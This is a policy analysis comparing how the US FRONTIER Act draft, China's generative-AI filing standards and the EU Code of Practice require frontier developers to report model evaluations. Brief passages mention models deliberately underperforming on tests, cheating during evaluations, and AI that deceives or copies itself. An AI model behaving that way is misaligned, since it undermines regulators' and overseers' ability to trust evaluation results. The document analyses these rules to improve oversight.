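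An investigation like this could expose a misleading claim about an evaluation, since the FTC could ask for the records behind it. But investigations look into suspected wrongdoing by particular companies and don't set a standing list of what every developer must report about each new model. Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

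### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could make disclosure compulsory again. Representative Jay Obernolte's House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and impose heavier duties on bigger developers. The draft of 22 July sets the following thresholds and main duties.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties concerning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model |
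| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, and regularly send Commerce a summary of risks from internal use of models |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a government-licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

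The transparency report must cover each assessment of catastrophic risk the developer made under its framework, the results, and how far it used third parties. It doesn't have to describe the harness, the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards. The 15% sentence might therefore satisfy the reporting duty, but it could break another clause, which bars developers from knowingly conveying a "false impression" in the report. If staff knew the score was low because the safeguards had blocked most attempts, leaving this out could be a violation. Enforcers would have to prove that staff knew, and the bill protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

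Smaller frontier developers have to report assessments made under their frameworks, but only large developers have to write a framework. A smaller company without one might therefore have no assessments to report.

The Under Secretary could make the requirements more precise by setting minimum standards for frameworks and prescribing formats for reports. Unlike the BIS questionnaires, these regulations would go through public consultation, so outside experts could point out missing questions before companies had to respond, but officials could not add questions as quickly as they could with a questionnaire.

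The bill relies mainly on outsiders to check developers. The compliance auditor would examine whether a large developer followed its own framework. The licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan naming its benchmarks, metrics and methods. The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate, with advice from expert panels if necessary. This uses scarce expertise sensibly, because officials would judge a few verifiers' methods rather than every developer's tests.

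The standard verifiers must apply is much less clear. They have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No benchmark can settle that, and two competent verifiers could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

An Under Secretary who doubted a verifier's report could demand the unredacted version and the supporting material, or order a new assessment to reproduce the findings. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. These powers are far stronger than the power to send another questionnaire with a seven-day deadline.

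The bill would shield verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier could still lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. That threat would be credible only if the government had enough other verifiers to do without one.

Congress was still considering the bill in October, according to Crowell & Moring. The July version would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Several states have already legislated on these subjects.

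## China's fixed question counts and pass marks

The US Commerce Department planned to send developers a questionnaire and leave its staff to write the questions. China instead publishes how many test questions a provider should write, how many of those it should draw for testing, and what share of the answers must be acceptable. An official can check most of these numbers against a filing without knowing how a language model works. However, the tests mainly check for forbidden content in a chatbot's answers and reveal little about dangerous abilities.

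### How a chatbot gets its filing number

Under Article 17 of China's July 2023 interim measures on generative AI, providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most services open to the public.

Developers must make an algorithm filing with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and a generative AI filing with its provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The algorithm filing is largely a formality, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The generative AI filing is much harder. A guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*,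 divides it into six steps.

1. The provider contacts the provincial CAC office and gets the filing form.
2. It prepares the documents, including a safety assessment report, the rules its staff follow when they label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
3. It carries out its own assessment and sets up test accounts, some with its added content filter and some without.
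4. It sends the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the provider revises the documents or adjusts the model, then resubmits.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the provider start over.

A service that only calls a model someone else has already filed can use a lighter registration that doesn't require a safety assessment report. As of 31 March 2025, 346 generative AI services had been filed, including DeepSeek's (Xinhua, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025).

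The provider files its test results before launch, so the CAC sees them while it can still stop the release. The BIS rule would not have guaranteed this. But the duty applies only to public services, so a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff does not have to file results for it.

### The numbers in the two documents

The test numbers first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced TC260-003 on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

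Both documents list the same 31 risks and set the same main tests of the model's answers. Eight of the risks concern "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting pornography. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

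| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The content bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the required 2,000 questions, and the provider decides how to distribute the other 870. The provider should update all the banks at least once a month.

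The third test prevents a model from passing by refusing every question. Such a model would do perfectly on the first two tests but fail the third, which consists of questions it must answer on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

The numbers are less binding than they look in the table. In TC260-003, the bank sizes are recommendations, and missing one doesn't affect the assessment report's overall conclusion. GB/T 45654 has only the 90% mark in its main text, with the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates in an appendix "for reference". The "T" in its number also marks the whole standard as recommended rather than compulsory. Still, its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, and a provider that ignored the appendix would risk not getting its filing number.

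The organisations that helped TC260 draft the 2025 standard include universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek. This is a practical way for a standards body to bring in expertise, but it also means that some companies helped write the standard they are tested against.

### A filing worked through

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot. It writes 2,000 content questions, with 100 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 21 or 22 on each of the other 14. It then draws 1,000 of the questions at random and checks the model's answers in three ways.

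- Human graders find a listed risk in 70 answers, so 93% pass.
- A keyword search flags 45 answers, so 95.5% pass.
- A classification model, which sorts text into categories, flags 85 answers, so 91.5% pass.

TC260-003 requires a pass rate of at least 90% under each method. The 2025 standard treats the keyword search and the classification model as one "technical" check. The company then draws 300 questions that the model must refuse, and the model refuses 288, or 96%. Of 300 questions that it must not refuse, it refuses 12, or 4%, so it passes every test.

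With 1,000 answers, the standard error of the 93% score is less than one percentage point, compared with nearly six for the invented cyber test with 40 tasks. But the 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together. If the model gave unacceptable answers to every question on eight of the 14 less-covered risks and acceptable answers to everything else, it would still score about 91%. Those eight could include invading people's privacy and endangering their health.

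The political and discrimination risks are better covered because of the refusal test. If the company spreads its must-refuse questions evenly over those 17 risks, each risk gets about 6% of the questions. A model that answered every question on just one risk would refuse only about 94% of the total and fail.

Neither document limits how often a provider may draw its sample, either. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to only 89% of the 2,000 questions, and would give the same answers each time. It should fail, but a random draw of 1,000 questions still has roughly a 9% chance of reaching 90%. If the company makes ten separate draws, it has about a 60% chance of at least one pass, and a report on that draw alone would look normal. A numbered list of every run would reveal the extra draws.

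### What an official can check without technical training

An official can count the questions in the bank and confirm that every listed risk has enough of them. It is also easy to recalculate the percentages and check that the documents are complete and, under TC260-003 (2024), that the right people signed the report. The provider may run the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it runs its own, TC260-003 requires signatures from the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part, although the legal representative may also sign in one of the other roles. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat this rule.

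The official can't tell from the report whether the questions were drawn at random, whether the company trained the model on them, how strictly the graders judged the answers, or whether the questions were difficult. "How do I overthrow the government?" counts towards the minimum as much as a subtle question that might mislead the model. TC260-003 requires supporting materials for each result, but it doesn't specifically require transcripts.

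The Chinese system handles safeguards better than the US ones. Both documents define model-generated content as the model's original output, before any other processing, so a filter that removes bad answers afterwards shouldn't raise the score. The Guangzhou guide lets officials check this by requiring test accounts without the added filter. An official could type in fifty of the filed questions and read the answers. A Chinese internet regulator already knows enough to judge whether an answer insults a national hero, but would need a virologist to judge an answer about virus design. The system is easy to run in large part because of this choice of subject, and that ease would not carry over to tests of dangerous abilities.

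### What the authorities test themselves

Under the Guangzhou procedure, both the provincial office and the national CAC examine the model rather than relying on the provider's report alone. The Decoder reports that the CAC has required companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to submit models for testing that includes many questions about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

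Outsiders know little about how these tests work. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content mattered most, but disagreed about whether provincial offices run tests or just forward documents. Some said the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations. The process could involve several rounds of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) until the CAC was satisfied. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. The government publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how many companies gave up.

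The published minimums may also be well below what the regulator expects. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, which reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. Both figures are at least ten times the written minimum. The first came from unnamed sources, and practice may have changed since.

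If officials doubt a filing, they can withhold its number, which prevents the service from launching. This gives them much more power than an agency that can only send follow-up questions, and partly makes up for the weakness of the written report. But it also lets them demand changes that no published rule requires.

### Are fixed numbers a good idea?

The best argument for fixed question counts and pass marks is that everyone knows what to do. A start-up can budget for 2,000 questions and a thousand graded answers, whereas a duty to carry out "appropriate testing" leaves it unsure how much to do. Fixed numbers also make omissions obvious. A provider with no questions on age discrimination can't hide the gap behind a general statement about its commitment to fairness. Officials can also process hundreds of filings with limited technical help, though one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC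 was struggling to keep up.

Every provider has the same pass mark, but their scores are hard to compare because each writes its own questions. A score of 93% at one company may reflect a much easier test than 91% at another. The must-answer test, for example, has to include questions on Chinese history. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a report that most Chinese chatbots rejected questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, but a provider whose chatbot does this can still pass by choosing other historical questions. Scores would be comparable if the CAC gave every model the same secret questions and published the results, but the written standard doesn't provide for this.

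Fixed tests also become outdated. Monthly updates help keep the questions current, and providers should update their keyword lists weekly. But the list of risks and the pass marks change only when somebody revises the standard. Both were the same in 2025 as in 2024, although the models had improved a great deal.

Training for the test is a more serious problem. GB/T 45654 suggests building a bank of risk questions, using it to optimise the model and then testing again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the questions for the final assessment separate, but the standard doesn't require providers to do so. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies...* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that agencies are helping companies train their chatbots to pass the Chinese test.

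How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the government wants chatbots to avoid certain subjects, and companies train them on thousands of varied questions until they do, the test has largely achieved its purpose. It would work much less well for dangerous abilities, because fine-tuning a model to refuse questions about malware may leave its ability to write malware intact. A 90% pass mark would also make little sense for dangerous abilities. A regulator may tolerate one offensive answer in ten, but a single set of correct instructions for a biological weapon could be a disaster.

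ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* calls political censorship the standard's "bottom line". That seems a fair description of its priorities, although many of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would concern regulators anywhere.

### Does the filing cover frontier risks?

In a brief passage, the 2024 document TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or threshold for any of these risks. Providers didn't even have to cover them in their safety assessments, because the passage was in chapter 4 and the assessments only had to address chapters 5 to 8.

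The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped its predecessor's passage on frontier risks, as ChinaTalk noted, and the final 2025 version doesn't restore it. The filing therefore does not cover these risks, and the standard requires less here than its predecessor did.

Some people in China are interested in going further. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a mostly Chinese writing group with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report is not binding and doesn't represent any government's position. A provider could comply fully with GB/T 45654 without telling the CAC whether its model can break into a computer system. However, other Chinese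 rules may require developers to report tests for dangerous capabilities, and Chinese companies can also face information requests from the EU.

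## The EU Code of Practice and its model reports

The EU's AI Act covers the dangerous abilities that China's chatbot filing leaves out, but the law itself gives little detail about how to test for them. Article 55 applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Their providers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Annex XI requires the technical documentation to describe the evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria, metrics and method of identifying limitations.

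In 2024 it was unclear what would satisfy these requirements. The Act required developers to use standardised protocols, but Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) observed in November that no standards existed to promote the quality of evaluations of general-purpose models.

The European Commission published the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until European standards exist, which could take three years or more, according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the main dates. The legal duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August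 2027 to make older models comply.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full (*Safety & Security Chapter*), contains the detailed rules on evaluations. It applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

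### Independent chairs, and what each side got

The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting. Three working groups, on risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, produced the safety and security chapter over nine months. Companies, civil-society groups and academics commented on drafts published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025.

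Under this arrangement, the AI Office could use outside expertise without letting the companies it would regulate write the text. The companies still had a good deal of influence, because they could refuse to sign a code they disliked.

The December draft contained key performance indicators, which were meant to show whether a company was keeping its commitments. The March draft dropped them, and later versions did not restore them. The many numbers in the final chapter are mostly deadlines and minimum amounts, such as 20 business days for a test or five sample outputs, and none sets a passing score. Developers decide which tests to run and what score is too dangerous, within general standards of quality.

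In a setback for civil-society groups, the final text no longer includes large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, as earlier drafts did. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is only an example to consider when looking for other risks. Protection for whistleblowers is also weak. The chapter lists not retaliating against them as one possible sign of a "healthy risk culture", and the chairs asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel because existing legal protection has gaps.

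The Code gives outside researchers better terms. After a release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one. If the evaluators follow certain rules, a company may not take legal action against them or close their accounts for testing a model or publishing what they find. It also normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections address the fear of losing accounts or facing legal threats, which has discouraged independent testing.

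### The framework comes first

Under Commitment 1, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework. For each of the four listed risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier would require, estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and explains who in the company is responsible for what.

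The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. Every update needs a date, a version number and an explanation of the changes.

Suppose the developer of the invented cyber test signs the Code, and its framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves 20% of the tasks. An official can compare two versions of the framework and see whether the company raised that figure from 10% just before the release, but judging whether 20% is sensible takes an expert. The Code also doesn't clearly require a framework to include a cut-off for each test. The developer could define the tier as "able to carry out a sophisticated attack without human help", argue that this is measurable, and decide after the test what score counts.

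At least once a year after a release, the company must assess whether its framework is still adequate and record any cases in which it didn't follow the framework. The AI Office should ask for that record, since understanding it takes no technical training.

### What goes into a model report

The model report is the confidential document that a signatory sends to the AI Office about a model's risks and tests. Commitment 7 sets out its contents. The developer has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop holding. It also has to document its evaluations, and this part of the Safety and Security chapter is far more specific than Annex XI. It requires:

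- "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks";
- a description of the tasks, how the developer ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities;
- a comparison of the scores with human baselines where these apply, and between model versions and test settings;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited";
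- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a description of the access and resources that internal and external testers had.

The 15% sentence from the invented system card would fall well short of this. The developer ran that test with the safeguards on. To compare the risks with and without them, it would also need to know what the model can do once someone gets around them. The appendix on evaluations calls for testers to have access to a version with the fewest safeguards. If that version solved 20 of the 40 tasks, the developer would have to include the result in the report. Even an official who knows nothing about hacking could see that one of the two required scores was missing.

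The Code covers most of the eleven demands in the model request. It doesn't explicitly require the number of attempts at each task, although a full description of how the developer ran the test ought to include that number. It also doesn't require separate results when a model cheats, or a confidence interval in every case. A model report could therefore give only one of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the developer regarded all three as relevant results.

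The word "relevant" gives the developer some discretion over what to report. A developer that decides an early test with an alarming score was poorly designed could leave the result out as irrelevant, and the AI Office might never learn of the test. The chapter requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years and supply them on request, but the Office would first need a reason to ask.

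### When the report arrives

A company should send the AI Office its report by the day the model goes on the market. It may send the report up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report straight away. The interim report has to contain the reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the wider risk landscape, but not the evaluation results, the description of the methods or the samples. The Office may therefore have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for about three weeks. The wait could have been much longer under the abandoned US reporting rule.

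Even when a company submits its report by the deadline, officials have no time to study it before the model's release, because the Code, unlike China's filing system, does not require the company to wait for their approval.

A company must update its report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a better way of testing. For each of its most capable models on the market, it must also send an update at least every six months unless nothing has changed, a more capable model is due for release in less than a month, or the model is no riskier than an earlier one.

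The duty to report begins when a company releases a model, so a model it uses only internally generally doesn't need its own report. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to run lighter tests at set points during development and to include in each model report a high-level description of how their next models may differ from the current one. The description would at least alert the AI Office to a stronger internal model, though it could be one paragraph with no scores.

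The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Independent researchers may never see enough detail to notice a weak test that officials missed.

### Five samples

The sampling rule is one of the best ideas in the chapter, because it gives the AI Office some raw evidence in every report. However, five transcripts will usually miss a problem that affects 5% of runs, and the company draws the sample. The Code doesn't require a numbered list of runs that the Office could sample from.

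Developers must also include any other transcripts that "materially inform" the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can later ask for a "sufficiently large number" of random samples. The Office should do so routinely, because a larger sample is much more likely to expose a rare problem. Developers can provide these samples only if they still have the transcripts. The chapter requires them to keep descriptions of evaluations for at least ten years, but it has no express rule on keeping every transcript.

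### The standard for the tests themselves

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test as run), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else could get the same result). Paskov and colleagues had proposed the same three qualities and a fourth, portability. The Code's glossary gives examples of how to demonstrate each of the three required qualities, but developers can choose other methods. The examples for internal validity include using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions and reading transcripts closely.

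The Code requires elicitation to be at least "state-of-the-art" and to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and test it with tools and software equivalent to those it is likely to have in real use. For example, a developer that expects customers to connect its model to a full set of hacking tools can't test it without comparable tools.

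The appendix also requires evaluation teams to have technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A PhD, recognised publications or three years of relevant work can serve as evidence of this. Teams also need enough computing power, staff and time, and the appendix gives 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

A non-specialist could check some of these requirements but not others.

| Requirement | What a non-specialist could check | What needs an expert |
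|---|---|---|
| Framework ready two weeks before release | The dates and the list of changes | Whether the risk tiers make sense |
| All relevant results, with methods | Whether the report covers every listed item | Whether a relevant test is missing |
| Five random samples per evaluation | The number of samples | Whether they support the reported score |
| Qualified testers with enough time | CVs, start dates and end dates | Whether their experience suits this test |
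| State-of-the-art elicitation | Whether the company has explained its choices | Whether a better method would raise the score |
| Independent external evaluation | Whether there was one, and any reason for its absence | Whether the evaluator did it well |

The elicitation requirement matters most for the score and is also the hardest to check.

### Who knows what the state of the art is?

The Safety and Security chapter defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. The companies therefore have a large say in what counts as best practice, which is also the baseline for defining the state of the art.

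The Code's "state of the art" standard for elicitation has an advantage over fixed numbers like China's because it can take account of new findings without being amended. For example, OpenAI's staff found that a harness had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games, which gave other testers a reason to check for the same fault. A signatory that ignored this finding in a similar later test would have trouble calling its elicitation state of the art.

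But an official can raise the finding only if they know about it. If a developer writes that it used "state-of-the-art scaffolding and prompt optimisation", a lawyer can't tell whether this is true. The developer probably knows more about the subject than anyone it reports to, and some of the best methods may be unpublished. The AI Office can at least ask for the company's reasons, because signatories must keep a record of why they chose a particular state-of-the-art method. It can then show them to someone who knows the field, such as a member of the European Commission's panel of 60 independent experts.

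Published guidance can also help define the phrase more precisely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its guide for outside testers in July 2026. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, notes that the guide includes specific recommendations on elicitation. An official could ask a developer which of those recommendations it followed.

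The AI Office is working out the meaning of other provisions with the companies. It meets signatories in a taskforce, whose fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt partly with monitoring after release. The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office also limited the use of marginal-risk clauses to exceptional circumstances and requires strict evidence. These clauses let a developer relax its safeguards because other models already pose a similar risk.

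The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains how to interpret Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility for risk within a company. It includes a detailed checklist for one of the commitment's three measures. Officials could use the checklist without technical training because it covers matters such as which committee oversees risk. A checklist for elicitation would be more valuable but would need frequent revision.

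Until something like that exists, reports from different companies will be hard to compare. The Code's headings are a start, but two companies can report results with little in common under the same heading. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that developers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that evaluations have less consistently addressed special arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which can change how risky a model is. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, wants requirements clear enough for a regulator in one country to interpret an evaluator's results from another.

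### The duty to bring in outsiders

If the AI Office can't judge a company's elicitation, it could rely on someone who can. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. These evaluators must get the same standard of access, information, time and resources as internal teams, subject to security checks. The company can't store or analyse their test runs without permission. The model report includes any of their reports that are available, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

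The duty has two exceptions. Under the first, a company doesn't need an external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. This is reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. However, the company can use a reference model released before the Code, which may never have gone through the full assessment, as long as the company knows that model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

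The other exception applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The search has to start early, and the appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient effort. The company can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The invented developer might keep a call for applications open for 20 business days and get three. It rejects one applicant for lack of experience and another for poor information security, and the third withdraws because the contract would let the company block publication. The developer reports that it found nobody suitable, adds a little to its safety margin and goes ahead. An official can confirm the dates of the call and ask for the applications, but whether the two rejections were fair depends on what "adequately qualified"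 means. The Code describes this only in general terms, as significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in evaluation, proper information security, and a promise to protect commercial secrets.

"Independent" is also open to interpretation. The glossary requires an evaluator to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and to reach its conclusions free from the company's control. An evaluator that gets 90% of its income from one developer clearly fails, but it is harder to judge one that gets 10%, or one that takes no money but can't do its work unless developers keep inviting it back.

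### The AI Office's scoring system for evaluators

The AI Office has spent part of 2026 trying to settle these questions. It already had a network of evaluators from workshops in December 2024 and April 2025. In spring 2025, members of such a network peer-reviewed outside tests to inform later EU legislation on evaluations (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*).

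In June 2026 the Office invited experts to help define the qualifications and independence that evaluators hired by developers should have (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). The exercise did not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own tests. The Office selected 20 organisations with a record in evaluation or AI governance, and 19 took part in the online workshop on 15 July.

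The Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on both qualities. Participants were generally positive but raised concerns and suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The Office published its response on 21 October with the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops, so it is guidance and not a binding list of approved evaluators.

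A scoring system would help officials with little technical knowledge. In the invented case, they could score the rejected applicants themselves and see whether the developer had turned away a qualified one. They would need experts once, to design the criteria, rather than every time a company chose an evaluator. The US FRONTIER Act would use licences for a similar purpose. However, a scoring system could reward evaluators for good paperwork more than for good judgement.

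Independence may be harder to score than qualifications. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between developers and evaluators, and possible conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) makes a sharper criticism, aimed at AEF-1, the standard that an association of evaluators wrote for its own field. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that AEF-1 can't prevent the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He regards the evaluators as captured by the industry, but these gaps alone don't support that claim. The gaps are still a useful test for the EU's criteria. A pending job offer, for example, doesn't obviously count as financial, operational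 or management dependence.

The Office has since moved on to embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November announces a workshop for January 2027 and asks who could grade embedded evaluators, on what grounds a company might redact or delay their findings, and whether they should rotate or wait before taking certain jobs. Embedded evaluators could see tests that a model report leaves out, but they would also spend months working alongside the people they assess, which makes the questions about independence more pressing.

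### Companies that did not sign

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made the same evaluation commitments as the others but must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta had announced on 18 July that it would not sign. No Chinese developer was on the list.

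Signing the Code does not prove that a company follows it. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI gave its own account of how its safety work matches the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

A company that hasn't signed the Code still has to comply with Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission suggests in its guidelines that the company could compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences. GovAI notes that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of such alternatives, so the voluntary Code also affects companies that rejected it.

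The French law firm UGGC Avocats writes in *AI Act* that signatories to the Code should benefit from a presumption of compliance, and that the Commission has announced stricter controls for companies that don't sign. The first point overstates the benefit, because the law reserves a formal presumption for companies that follow European harmonised standards. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show compliance, and probably fewer questions.

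Not signing the Code could make the most difference to the duty to use external evaluators. Article 55 doesn't mention them, so Meta, for example, could argue that thorough tests by its own staff are enough. The European Commission describes outside evaluators as a key element in assessing and mitigating systemic risks under the same article, so it would probably want a good reason for their absence. The first formal information requests from the Commission's AI Office, in late August 2026, covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

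## The EU's binding information requests and its power to test models

The AI Office sent its August 2026 requests under Article 91 of the AI Act, which applies to all providers of general-purpose models, including those that did not sign the Code of Practice. If the answers fall short, the Commission can test the model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine. Under the abandoned US reporting rule, officials who doubted an answer would mostly have had to send more questions.

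Before August, the AI Office had to rely on providers to cooperate voluntarily. In March, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026), an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information. The larger providers were slow to produce even the training data summary that the Act requires.

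### From a question to a fine

A case that went all the way would have five stages.

1. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it asks for anything formally. This stage is optional.
2. The Commission sends an information request. It can ask for the documentation that the Act already requires the developer to draw up, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 91* lists what the request must contain: its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
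3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. The Commission can require corrective measures under Article 93. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that it can tell a company to meet its obligations or reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.
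5. The Commission can impose a fine. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk without first finding a company's answer to an information request insufficient, for example after its panel of outside scientists issues a formal alert. It can also fine a company for a bad answer without testing the model.

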